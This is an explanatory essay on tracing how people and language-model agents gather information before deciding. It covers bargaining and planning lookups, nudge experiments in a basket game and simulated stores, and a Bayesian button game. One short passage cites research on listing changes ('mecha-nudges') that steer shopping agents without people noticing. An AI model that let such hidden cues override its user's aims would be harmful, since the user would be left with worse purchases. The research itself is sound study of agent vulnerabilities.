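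Low stakes probably do not fully explain such failures. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants play a game that backward induction can solve. But the show does not hide information in boxes that contestants must open, so its recordings cannot show which information a contestant ignored.

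### Lookups that a strategy requires

Costa‐Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal‐Form Games*, turned the reasoning behind the bargaining study into general rules for linking a strategy to a search. The first, occurrence, is that any hidden information a strategy depends on must appear among the lookups. The second, adjacency, is that two pieces of information the strategy combines directly should appear next to each other in the lookup sequence. For backward induction, occurrence requires looking up the second and third pies, and adjacency requires moving between them.

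The participants played 18 games in which both players chose at the same time and each player's payoff depended on both choices. In each game, between 8 and 16 payoffs were hidden in closed boxes. A player who assumes that the opponent chooses at random needs to see only their own payoffs. A player who tries to predict the opponent's choice must also open the opponent's payoffs, so under the occurrence criterion, a player who leaves those boxes closed cannot have used that strategy.

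The lookups also distinguished between strategies that led to the same choices. An optimistic player, who picks the option with the highest possible payoff, would have made the same choice in every game as a player who assumes that the opponent chooses at random. Once the analysis included the lookups, the optimistic strategy lost its importance. Assuming a random opponent and assuming an opponent who makes that same assumption together accounted for about 90% of the participants. Costa‐Gomes and colleagues also found that departures from the search pattern expected under equilibrium helped predict departures from equilibrium choices.

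The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economic theory is meant to explain decisions and should be tested only on decisions, which would exclude records of what players looked at. Crawford replied that a player who makes the equilibrium offer without looking up the pie sizes it depends on cannot be making it for the reasons the theory assumes. There is then no reason to expect the same player to get the next game right.

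### Planning as a series of costly lookups

Players could open pies without penalty, so a self-interested player had no good reason to leave one closed. Outside the laboratory, looking further usually takes time or money, so stopping early can be the right decision. To judge such a search, researchers need to know how much searching would have been worthwhile.

Researchers have studied planning with a task called Mouselab-MDP. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions in which each action determines a reward and the next situation. The participant guides a cartoon spider along the threads of a web. Each location on the web holds a gain or a loss, which stays hidden until the participant clicks there. Each click incurs a fee or a delay. When participants have seen enough, they move the spider with the arrow keys and collect the gains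 and losses along their route.

The record of clicks contains far more information than the route. One version of the task had eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

The researchers model the clicking itself as a Markov decision process. The situation is the set of rewards revealed so far, and the possible actions are to click on another location or to stop. Each click has a fixed cost. Stopping earns the expected value of the best route given what the participant knows:

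value of stopping = the highest total among all routes, counting revealed rewards at their actual value and hidden ones at their average

The best search strategy maximises the expected value of stopping minus the cost of all earlier clicks. Researchers call this strategy resource-rational, meaning it is the best available once the resources used in thinking are counted.

When to stop clicking depends on that cost. Suppose there are several routes with one location each, and every location is equally likely to hold −10, −5, +5 or +10 points. Choosing blindly earns zero points on average. After clicking to reveal one route's value, the participant can take that route if it holds +5 or +10 and otherwise choose another blindly. This earns an average of (5 + 10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 3.75 points, so the first click is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.75 points.

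When the first click reveals +5, a second click helps only if it reveals +10. That has a probability of one quarter and would add 5 points, so a second click gains 1.25 points on average. The participant should therefore continue if each click deducts 1 point and stop if each deducts 2. A record of one click followed by a choice contains an error when the deduction is 1 point but not when it is 2. If the first click reveals +10, the participant should stop whatever the deduction, because no higher value exists.

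Researchers have applied the same approach to the tables described earlier. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* uses gambles with hidden payoffs and a fixed fee for every click. A basket game that other researchers have given to language models is also based on a resource-rational model.

### How well people plan their clicks

In the first of four experiments with the spider task, 95 people each planned 25 routes of three moves. Each click brought a three-second delay, and participants could click only on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed. They earned 0.92 points less per web than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, but 4.94 points more than random clicking.

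The resource-rational model clicked along the route that looked best so far between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click. Participants did so 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

Participants were less accurate at deciding when to stop. The model's decision to stop depends mainly on how far the best route is ahead of the next best, and less on how good the best route is. In a statistical analysis of when people stopped, the size of the lead had about a third of the weight it had for the model, while the value of the best route had nearly the same weight. General carelessness should have weakened both effects, so participants seem to have had specific difficulty comparing routes when deciding whether they had seen enough.

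A later experiment allowed people to click anywhere. In one condition, rewards near the start ranged only from −2 to +2, while those at the end ranged from −18 to +18. Unlike most of the bargainers, participants in this condition most often began at the end, by clicking on a final location. When the rewards had the same range everywhere, participants preferred to start with the nearest locations, even though starting with the first or second step was equally good according to the model.

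So people can start from the end when the task makes the advantage of doing so clear. The planners knew where the large rewards were, practised on many webs and saw their score after each one. The bargainers got no feedback between games, and their last pie was the smallest, which may have made it look the least important. Unlike the planners, they also had to predict another person's decisions.

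In the fourth experiment, participants acted as travel agents. They planned a route through some of 11 cities and had to type a city's name into a search box to see its hotel price, much like an AI agent calling a search tool. The resource-rational model again predicted people's behaviour best, once the researchers added a preference for looking at the next city along the road. People departed from that preference in 7.2% of lookups, and more often when doing so was more useful.

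### Inferring a planning strategy from clicks

A participant whose search falls short of the resource-rational model's standard must be using some other strategy. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to identify that strategy separately for each web.

They began by reading through the click sequences from an experiment with a web of six routes. Whenever a sequence didn't fit any strategy on their list, they added a new one, and they ended up with 79. Some are very simple, such as clicking on nothing or looking only at the nearest locations. One searches the final locations until it finds a large gain and then stops. Others are standard methods from computer science. A clustering algorithm sorted the 79 into 13 types by how similar their clicks were.

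People rarely follow a strategy perfectly, so the method treats each strategy as a set of probabilities. It describes every possible click by 51 features, such as how many steps ahead the location is and how uncertain its reward is. It also includes features that bear on stopping, for instance whether the participant has already found a route worth at least $48. A strategy gives each feature a weight, and the weighted features add up to a score for each click. The probability of a click is then:

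probability of a click = exp(score ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all available clicks, including the option to stop

The number τ sets how closely people follow the strategy. They nearly always choose the click with the highest score when τ is small and click almost at random when it is large.

An example with two strategies and invented probabilities shows how the inference works. On the web with six final locations, a far-sighted strategy gives each of them a 15% chance of being clicked first, and a short-sighted strategy gives each 1%. If the participant clicks on a final location, the odds favour the far-sighted strategy by 15 to 1. If the next click is on another final location, to which the far-sighted strategy now gives 18% and the short-sighted one still 1%, the odds become 15 × 18, or 270, to 1.

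Other sequences fit several strategies, such as when a participant clicks on one final location, finds a large gain and stops. Jain and colleagues therefore also use evidence from neighbouring webs. They assume that a person keeps one strategy throughout a web, then either repeats it on the next or switches to any of the other 78 with equal probability. This makes the whole series a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen sequence of strategies produces the visible clicks. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such models, finds the most probable sequence.

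The team tested the method on 2,500 simulated participants, each completing 31 webs with known strategies. It identified the correct strategy on 80% of the webs and the correct type on 92%, whereas guessing among 79 strategies would be right about 1% of the time. The clicks therefore contain enough information to tell the listed strategies apart. The test is weaker evidence of accuracy with real people, because the simulated participants used only listed strategies and a real person may use one the researchers never noticed. Researchers have since developed an algorithm that finds and describes strategies automatically, which reduces the reliance on people to spot them.

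With real participants, the best-fitting strategy gave each click an average probability of 0.38 on the original kind of web, compared with 0.10 for random clicking. Even with a perfect fit, the average would be well below 1, because many strategies choose at random among equally good locations.

Another test used 164 people in three groups. The best strategy on their web was to search the final locations for the highest gain and then stop. One group learned after every click how useful it had been and which click would have followed the best strategy. By the method's estimate, this group used the best strategy on 58% of the webs, compared with 31% for a group without feedback and 24% for a third group, which learned only whether its moves had been good and had to wait after bad ones.

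People predictably click better after being told where to click, and Jain and colleagues ran this comparison mainly to check that their method would detect the change. The third group's result is more informative. Those participants learned that a move was wrong but not which part of their planning had produced it, and their searches got no better than those of people who had no feedback.

### What a lookup proves

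These inferences all assume that people use what they open and do not use what they leave closed. The second assumption is much safer, but it fails when a person can get the information another way. The bargaining experimenters ruled out notes and made memory unreliable by varying the pies, but players could still guess. Each pie was about half the size of the one before, so a player who saw a second pie of $2.50 could have guessed that the third was about $1.25 and made nearly the right offer without opening it. Few can have done this successfully, since the players who skipped a later pie tended to make offers far from the equilibrium.

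An AI agent has more ways to get information without an obvious lookup. The valve manufacturer's agent might have seen Alder's certificate mentioned in a list of search results, or learned about it in training. Because the agent never opened the audit report, we know it did not use the report. But we can conclude that it ignored the certificate only if it had no other way to learn about the lapse.

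An opened box is weaker evidence. Crawford acknowledges that a player could open all the pies in any order, memorise them and do all the thinking afterwards, in which case the order would reveal nothing. He argues that this is uncommon because players kept reopening boxes, which they would not need to do if they had memorised the contents, and because players trained in backward induction did search backward. However, the training result shows only that people who reason backward tend to look backward. Some people who look forward may also reason backward.

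Viewing time is no more reliable. The researchers discard box openings shorter than 0.18 seconds as too brief for participants to read the contents, but they have no similar test for long ones. In the later experiments, participants sometimes left a box open while they stared out of the window.

The planning studies similarly assume that clicking on a location stands for thinking about going there. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* calls this a "dramatic simplification" of what people do when they plan. The 79 strategies specify where to click next and when to stop, so they cannot be used to identify a participant who reveals all the right locations and then adds them up wrongly. The chosen route can show that something went wrong after the search, as when somebody reveals two complete routes and takes the worse one, but the clicks don't show whether the error was in the addition,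 the choice or the key press.

Changing a piece of information is a better way to find out whether someone used it. In the bargaining game, an experimenter could reduce the third pie from $1.25 to $0.50 and leave the other two alone. A self-interested player who reasons backward should then raise the opening offer from $1.25 to $2.00, because the opponent can now keep $2.00 of the second pie. If a player opens the third box in both games but makes the same offer, the lookup had no effect on the decision.

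## Language models in the hidden-basket game

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models, using a game that records every lookup and charges for it. Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths published such a game in 2023 to study how nudges affect people. A nudge is a change in presentation that removes no option, such as a preselected default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game and compared them with the original human players. Their preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), covers eight of these models and describes the method in more detail.

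The models play in text. They receive a table with a question mark in every cell, and they call one function to reveal a cell and another to choose a basket. Revealing a cell is the only way to learn its number, so the trajectory records every cell the model looked up.

### What a lookup costs

The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds between 0 and 10 prizes of each type, with an average of 5. The player can see how many points each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30. The hidden cells contain the number of prizes of each type in each basket.

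net score = sum of (value of each prize type × number of those prizes in the chosen basket) − cost of the cells opened

The game's instructions include this table with every cell open. The bottom row adds up what each basket is worth.

| | Points each | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Prize B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
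| Prize C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Prize D | 16 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Prize E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 125 | 155 | 140 | 169 | 182 |

A player who opens nothing and picks at random averages about 150 points over many games, because the average cell holds 5 prizes and the values add up to 30. On this table, a random pick averages 154.

Opening a cell deducts 2 points, so opening a row deducts 10. Row D is the best one to open, since its prize carries more than half of the total value. Opening it reveals that baskets 4 and 5 have the most D prizes. A player who then picks one of the two at random earns 175.5 points on average, or 165.5 after the deduction. Opening row B deducts the same amount, but the baskets differ by at most 2 points there. A player who opens all 25 cells is sure to find basket 5 but loses 50 points and keeps only 132, fewer than a random pick would earn.

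Playing well means opening a few cells in the valuable rows. According to the resource-rational model behind the game, the best possible strategy earns about 184 points on average.

### Four nudges

Cherep and colleagues tested four changes to the game:

- With a *default*, the player could accept or decline one basket at the start. This was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value.
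- With a *suggestion*, the game recommended a random basket, either at the start or after the player had made a first choice, and revealed one of its larger cells for free.
- With *highlighting*, the cells in one random row cost 1 point each and all others cost 3.
- With an *optimal nudge*, six cells were already open, including three that the resource-rational model had selected as most useful to people.

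Each model played 300 to 340 games per nudge under each of three prompts. One prompt contained only the instructions, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third added 12 games played by people.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 94–100% for seven models |
| Took a basket suggested at the start | 35% | 62–99% for the eight models in the preprint |
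| Took a basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | 42–77% for many, but 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for o3 Mini |
| Opened the cheap row first when another row was more valuable | 57% | 83–100% for eight models |

When no default was offered, people chose the same basket in 51% of games, and most models were close to that. Three of the stronger reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in any row of the table.

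A strong response to a nudge can be correct. In the table above, the default would be basket 5, which is also the best basket. If C prizes were worth 26 points and all the others 1 point, basket 5 would be worth 128 points and basket 3 would be worth 150. So a careful player should accept the default when the prizes have similar values and check it when one prize is worth much more than the others. People did not do this either. According to the preprint, they accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

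Highlighting a row lowers the cost of opening it as well as drawing attention to it. Suppose three prizes are worth 16, 13 and 1 points, and the 13-point row is highlighted. Opening that row first costs 5 points instead of 15 and reveals nearly as much, but the analysis counts it as following a misleading cue.

A player who has already searched and found a good basket has more reason to refuse a random one, so a large drop in acceptance between early and late suggestions also does not necessarily show instability. Cherep and colleagues treat it as a sign of instability because the timing does not change what a random basket is worth. The earnings are clearer evidence of a problem. People earned 171 to 174 points with suggestions, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

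### What the models opened

To compare how much people and models searched, the team counted the cells opened in each game and calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If people open four cells or fewer in 80% of games and a model does so in 10%, the gap at four cells is 0.70, and D is at least that large. D ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

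Nearly all models differed significantly from people, with distances from 0.27 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose a basket without opening anything. GPT-4o Mini opened many cells, often in multiples of five, which suggests it was uncovering whole rows or columns.

The measure D uses only the number of openings, so it would not distinguish a player who opens row D from one who opens five cells at random. The researchers therefore also mapped where the openings fell. People spread their openings evenly over the table. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left, and on the largest tables Claude 3 Haiku also favoured the diagonal.

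If a model opens only the left-hand columns of the table above, the opened cells don't show that basket 5 is good. Opening the diagonal from top left to bottom right uses 10 points, the same as opening row D, but reveals a different prize for each basket. Only the cell for basket 4 contains a D prize, so the diagonal reveals a fair amount about that basket and little about the other four.

These faults are in the search stage, but it is less clear whether they explain how the models respond to nudges. Giving the models examples of human games made some of them search more like humans. In the suggestion experiment, GPT-4o's distance from human search fell to 0.12, which was no longer significant. But the examples did little to reduce the models' sensitivity to nudges. If poor search were the main cause of that sensitivity, improving it should have helped more.

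Another possible cause is that models treat cues in their surroundings as instructions, a tendency Cherep and colleagues mention. A model that reads "Do you want to choose basket 3?" as a request has no reason to open any cells. The lookup record is consistent with this explanation, but also with a model that understood the offer and judged searching to be a waste of points.

### The same score from different searches

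The default experiment in the preprint shows how little an outcome can reveal about the process that produced it. The middle columns of this table describe games without a default, and the last column gives the score when a default was available.

| | Search without a default | Score without a default | Score with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | a few cells, spread evenly | 160.91 | 174.92 |
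| GPT-4o Mini | many cells, often whole rows or columns | 142.95 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | mostly the left and the diagonal | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| o3 Mini | closer to people's | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o | closer to people's | 162.70 | 179.54 |

The four models' scores agree to two decimal places because all four took the default in every game, so they earned whatever the default baskets were worth, regardless of how they searched. Without the default, GPT-4o Mini did worse than a random pick. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that the models were equally good at the game and at least as good as people, whose score was lower, but not significantly.

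Compliance did not lower the models' scores in this game, because always taking the default earned at least as much as people's more selective approach. This complicates the claim that the models were too compliant. Compliance becomes dangerous when whoever sets the default has different aims from the player.

Across the experiments, Cherep and colleagues compared how far each model was from people in earnings and in behaviour, dividing each difference by the spread of the data to put them on one scale. The gaps in behaviour were often larger. This may be partly because earnings depend heavily on which numbers happen to be in the table, which increases their spread and makes any given difference look smaller.

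The optimal nudges were meant to test whether models use good information when they get it. With six cells already open, people earned an average of 163 points when all six were random, 170 when three held extreme values, and 175 when the resource-rational model had selected three. GPT-5 followed the same pattern with higher scores of 172, 177 and 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between about 130 and 138, which the researchers interpreted as possible insensitivity to the value of information. But it also kept opening many cells at 2 points each, and its net score doesn't separate the points lost by misreading the free cells from those lost by opening more.

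### What more reasoning changed

Developers can set how much a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts. The usual measure is the number of reasoning tokens, short pieces of text the model generates as it works. Cherep and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

At minimal effort, GPT-5 took the default in 99% of games. At medium effort, all three models took the default less often than people did. GPT-5 followed early suggestions in 64% of games at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, but at medium effort its rate was no longer significantly higher than people's. The results for highlighting were mixed. With more reasoning, GPT-5 was less likely to start by opening the cheap but less valuable row, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to.

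Even at low effort, GPT-5 used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step. A game with a default takes between 1 and 12 steps, so one game could use up to about 6,000 tokens. The team estimated that these games cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when a default was present, perhaps because it spent tokens evaluating the offer. Token counts could therefore serve as a rough equivalent of viewing time, though they would be just as ambiguous.

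Whether the extra reasoning is worth its cost depends on the stakes. The human players received one cent for every 30 points, so the best possible strategy would have earned them only about 1.1 cents more per game than random picks. A model's reasoning could easily cost more than that. The same cost would hardly matter for an order of 500 valves.

### Shopping agents without lookup records

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models shopped in a copy of an online store. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and was told to put the best product in the cart. Software between the store and the agent could change prices or insert lines such as "This product is a best seller!" The team ran more than 80,000 trials and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between the same pairs of products.

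A higher rating increased the chance that people chose a product by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For 14 of the 17 models, the increase was between roughly 30 and 80 points. When the researchers paired products with equal ratings, price became the main influence, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93. When the prices were equal too, the inserted lines shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 points, compared with 31 in the original pairs. Which product had the lower price or higher rating mattered much more than the size of the difference.

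Cherep and colleagues infer from this pattern that many agents decide by rating, then by price, and only then by the nudge. This is close to the lexicographic rule. They could infer it from choices alone because they removed one difference at a time. Deciding in this order is not obviously wrong, since an agent told only to buy the best product has some reason to trust a higher rating.

The study shows little about how the agents searched. The researchers instructed them to visit every tab and write down what they found, so it is unclear whether an agent would have looked at both products unprompted. The researchers report how many actions the agents took before choosing, and they used GPT-4o to identify the deciding factors in the agents' written reasoning. The attributes it identified matched the effects on choices fairly well, but the full sequence of rating, price and nudge was hard to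 find in the reasoning.

A record of what each agent looked up would have distinguished faults that look the same in these data. The agents had to scroll to see any part of a page that did not fit on the screen. An agent that buys the higher-rated headphones without scrolling to the description has searched too little. Another may read the description, learn that the headphones lack a microphone the user needs, and buy them anyway.

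Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, faced the same limit in a simulated grocery store. They ran 3,600 agents based on six models, and each agent chose one of two products in six categories. In some runs the store preselected a product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers balanced the nudged products so that, without a nudge, agents would pick them half the time.

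| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning made agents less likely to accept a default and slightly more likely to follow other customers, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time with reasoning off and 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, with high reasoning.

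Halimeh and colleagues explain the results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. They argue that defaults influence agents that do not reflect, whereas social cues influence agents only if they reflect on them. This is a claim about process, but the main analysis uses only the final selections. An agent that kept the preselected milk may have compared both cartons and preferred that one, or may never have considered the other. The products also appeared side by side, so even a full log would not show the agent looking up each one separately. If customer satisfaction is a sign of quality, following it may be sensible, and the rise from 96% to 98% would then be an improvement.

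The team examined the models' process only in a preliminary test, which changed how they interpreted their results. They asked the models to count letters in words such as "waspbewwy", with reasoning off and on. The two Claude models got every answer right even with reasoning off, because they nearly always spelled the words out in their visible answers. GPT-5.4 did this only 5% of the time. "Reasoning off" therefore did not mean the same thing for every model, and the researchers warn against concluding from the Claude results that deliberation makes no difference.

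Recording lookups is practical in realistic tasks too. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people answered 500 questions about a collection of documents using the same kind of keyword search as the agents. With the logs, researchers can compare how many searches people and agents needed and how they reworded their queries, as well as their accuracy.

Such records will matter more if sellers start to design for agents. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers may be able to detect and remove malicious attacks, but that ordinary nudges will always be there. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, study changes to product listings that influence agents without making the choice noticeably worse for people, so a person checking the page would see nothing wrong with it.

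### Are people the right standard?

Many of these comparisons treat human behaviour as the reference point, although reading takes different amounts of effort for people and models. A person who opens a cell in the basket game loses 2 points and spends time and effort. Suppose opening a cell would raise the expected reward by 3 points, for a net gain of 1 point. Someone who would give up 1.5 points to avoid the effort should leave the cell closed, while a player who reads effortlessly should open it. So a model that opens more cells than people do may be searching better than they are.

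Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two general errors that apply here. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's strategy because it differs from the human one, and auxiliary oversight is overlooking an incidental obstacle that keeps a capable model from performing well. The table's format could be such an obstacle. Cherep's team tried several formats and kept the one that gave the most reliable behaviour, but a preference for the left-hand columns might still come from how a model processes rows of text.

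The best reply is that the game has its own standard, the net score, which subtracts the same number of points for each cell any player opens. GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points without a default, significantly below the 150 that a player could earn by opening nothing. Its lookups lost it more points than they gained, even if reading was otherwise effortless for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the opposite mistake of opening nothing, which would be harder to excuse if reading took it no effort. GPT-5 also searched differently from people, but it earned 167 points to their 161, so the difference was not a fault.

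This reply does not apply to the claim that models are hypersensitive, because "hypersensitive" means more sensitive than people, and the extra sensitivity did no harm in the default experiment. For this claim, Cherep and colleagues instead use human behaviour as a baseline for how predictable an agent's reactions are, arguing that users tend to expect agents to react roughly as a person would. For example, a manufacturer may assume that its purchasing agent will read the audit report before accepting a recommended supplier. If the agent accepts every recommendation without reading the report, the manufacturer needs to know, even if the recommendations have been good so far.

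## Separating poor evidence gathering from poor use of evidence

A net score like the one in the basket game combines the effects of poor searching and poor use of what was found. For a single purchase, the manufacturer could separate the two faults by giving an experienced buyer the documents its agent collected. If the buyer chooses Birch, the agent had the evidence it needed and used it badly. If the buyer also chooses Alder, because the audit report is missing from the documents, the agent failed to gather the right evidence.

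In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a calculation can take the place of the experienced buyer. They released an earlier version of the study in February 2026 as *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*.

### Four buttons

The game has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button is biased and shows red with probability 0.9, while the other three show red with probability 0.5. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the biased button. Only that answer affects the score. In each round, the game may block up to three buttons at random, which shows what players choose when their preferred button is unavailable.

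Every button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies each button's probability by how likely the latest result would be if that button were biased, then rescales the four numbers so that they add up to 1. If A shows red:

probability of A = (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.225 ÷ 0.6 = 0.375

A second red on A raises this to 0.3375 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.52. If the third draw from A is green, the probability drops to about 0.18, below its starting value. Each red multiplies A's weight relative to the other buttons by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so it takes three reds to outweigh one green.

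The same arithmetic can be used to choose which button to press. Suppose A has shown red once and one draw remains. Pressing B is useless because A ties with B if B shows red and is still the favourite if B shows green. The player would be right 37.5% of the time, the same as if they answered A immediately. Pressing A again shows red 65% of the time, and A is then right in 52% of cases. If it shows green, the player switches to another button, which is right in 30% of cases. Overall, a player who presses A again is right 44% of the time.

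Guiomar and colleagues used backward induction to find the best draw after each of the 490,314 possible combinations of results. With these probabilities, the best choice is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. A player who does this and then names the most probable button is right 41.7% of the time after two draws and 83.4% after 15. The average over all game lengths is 67.8%.

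### Two losses

To find out where an agent falls short of that average, the researchers keep its draws and replace only its final answer with the most probable button. This gives a success rate in between the agent's own and the optimal one:

inference loss = success with the agent's draws and the best answers − the agent's actual success

sampling loss = success of the optimal player − success with the agent's draws and the best answers

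A hypothetical agent is right in 50% of its games. If it had always given the best answer given its draws, it would have been right in 62%. The optimal player is right in 68%. The agent's inference loss is therefore 12 percentage points (62 − 50), and its sampling loss is 6 (68 − 62).

One real game with 15 draws ended with these results:

| | Red | Green | Probability of being biased |
|---|---|---|---|
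| A | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answered C. It reasoned, "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased", which covers only the first two draws. At high effort, it tallied all 15 draws and correctly answered A. The evidence was identical, so the low-effort mistake must lie in how the model used it.

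The draws were also imperfect, because in three of the nine later rounds that offered a choice, the agent did not press the most probable button. In one of those rounds it pressed A, which turned out to be the biased button, so departing from the best rule happened to help. The two losses are therefore meaningful only as averages over many games, and they can't show which fault spoiled a particular game.

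A right answer can also come from a wrong rule. In the high-effort run, gpt-oss-20b chose A because A had the highest share of reds, 75% against 71% for C. By the same rule, it would choose a button that showed red on its only draw over one that showed red on nine of ten draws, although the second button is about 22 times as likely to be biased. The wording of the task may encourage this rule, since one published version of the prompt ends with a question about which button "had the highest ratio of RED". If a model answers that question literally, it has a framing problem, but the calculation counts it as inference loss.

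### What people and models lost

Forty-six people played 100 games each, and 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting played at least 1,400 games each. Eight of the models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Average loss in percentage points | Sampling | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight reasoning models, low effort | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| The same models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

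People were right in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 Mini at high effort. Individual scores ranged from 37% to 77%. The highest scores are above the optimal player's average because luck still affects scores over 100 games.

People and high-effort models reached similar success rates, but people sampled almost optimally and lost most of their points on the final answer, while the models answered well from weaker evidence. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was significant in all but one case. The Centaur models performed near chance, even though other researchers had fine-tuned them on human choices from psychology experiments.

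Higher effort removed about four fifths of the models' inference loss but only a little over a third of their sampling loss. A lack of computation doesn't explain the difference, because at high effort gpt-oss-20b generated roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each draw and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

Across all the model conditions, inference loss had a correlation of −0.99 with success, and sampling loss had a correlation of −0.70. These figures follow partly from how the losses are defined, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that inference matters more. The two losses always add up to the gap between an agent and the optimal player, so whichever varies more between models will correlate more strongly with success.

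The game also leaves more room for loss from poor final answers than from poor sampling. In simulations, an otherwise optimal player lost only about 7 points when its draws followed the evidence less closely, but 39 points when its final answers did. The models' remaining sampling loss of 5.1 points is therefore more serious than it looks. In a task where the outcome depends on one missing document, as in the valve purchase, poor gathering could easily do more harm than poor reasoning.

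### Four ways to depart from the ideal

The losses show which part of the decision went wrong but not how. To find out, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of behaviour that starts from perfect Bayesian updating and allows departures in memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of blocked buttons.

*Memory* determines how much each draw counts. Every draw changes a button's evidence score by the logarithm of its effect on the odds, so a red adds 0.59 and a green subtracts 1.61. The memory score after *t* draws is a weighted sum of these changes, and the weight of draw *u* depends on a parameter β:

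- If β is 0, every draw has weight 1, which is perfect memory.
- If β is positive, the weight is exp(−β × (*t* − *u*)), so old draws fade. The researchers call this forgetful.
- If β is negative, the weight is exp(β × (*u* − 1)), so the earliest draws dominate. They call this stubborn.

After two reds and a green on A, a player with perfect memory gives A a probability of 0.18. A stubborn player (β = −1) still gives it 0.37, as if only the first red had happened. A forgetful player (β = 1) gives it 0.08.

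The other three departures affect how memory turns into a press or an answer. Each button receives a score, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that score:

score for a draw = *m* × (*n* ÷ *T*) × memory + log(bias) + γ (if it was the last button pressed) − θ (if it is blocked)

score for the final answer = κ × memory + log(bias)

Here *T* is the number of draws in the game, and *n* is one more than the number of valid results so far. The *strategy* parameters, *m* and κ, set how closely draws and answers follow the evidence. With perfect memory and no bias, a player whose κ is 1 chooses each button with a probability equal to the probability that it is the biased one. In the 15-draw game above, that player would answer A 44% of the time. Raising κ to 2 increases this to 62%, and when κ is 0 the evidence has no influence on the answer. *Choice bias* covers a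 preference for certain buttons and a tendency to repeat the last press, which is set by γ. *Awareness of blocked buttons* is θ, and an agent with a low θ keeps trying to press buttons it can't use.

| | Memory (β) | Draws follow evidence (*m*) | Answers follow evidence (κ) | Repetition (γ) | Avoids blocked buttons (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | 0.00 | 3.76 | 10.51 | 0.65 | 55.0 |
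| People | 0.08 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.06 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, high effort | −0.01 | 0.63 | 2.06 | 0.05 | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.05 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 3.5 |

At low effort, both models in the table play badly, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5 weighs old and new draws almost equally but makes little use of them, often pressing the same button again. For gpt-oss-20b, the second draw counts about a tenth as much as the first, which fits its remark about C. Biases towards particular buttons also vary. GPT-5 Mini at low effort had a bias weight of 0.59 for drawing A and 0.02 for drawing D, similar to some models' preference for the left-hand columns in the basket game.

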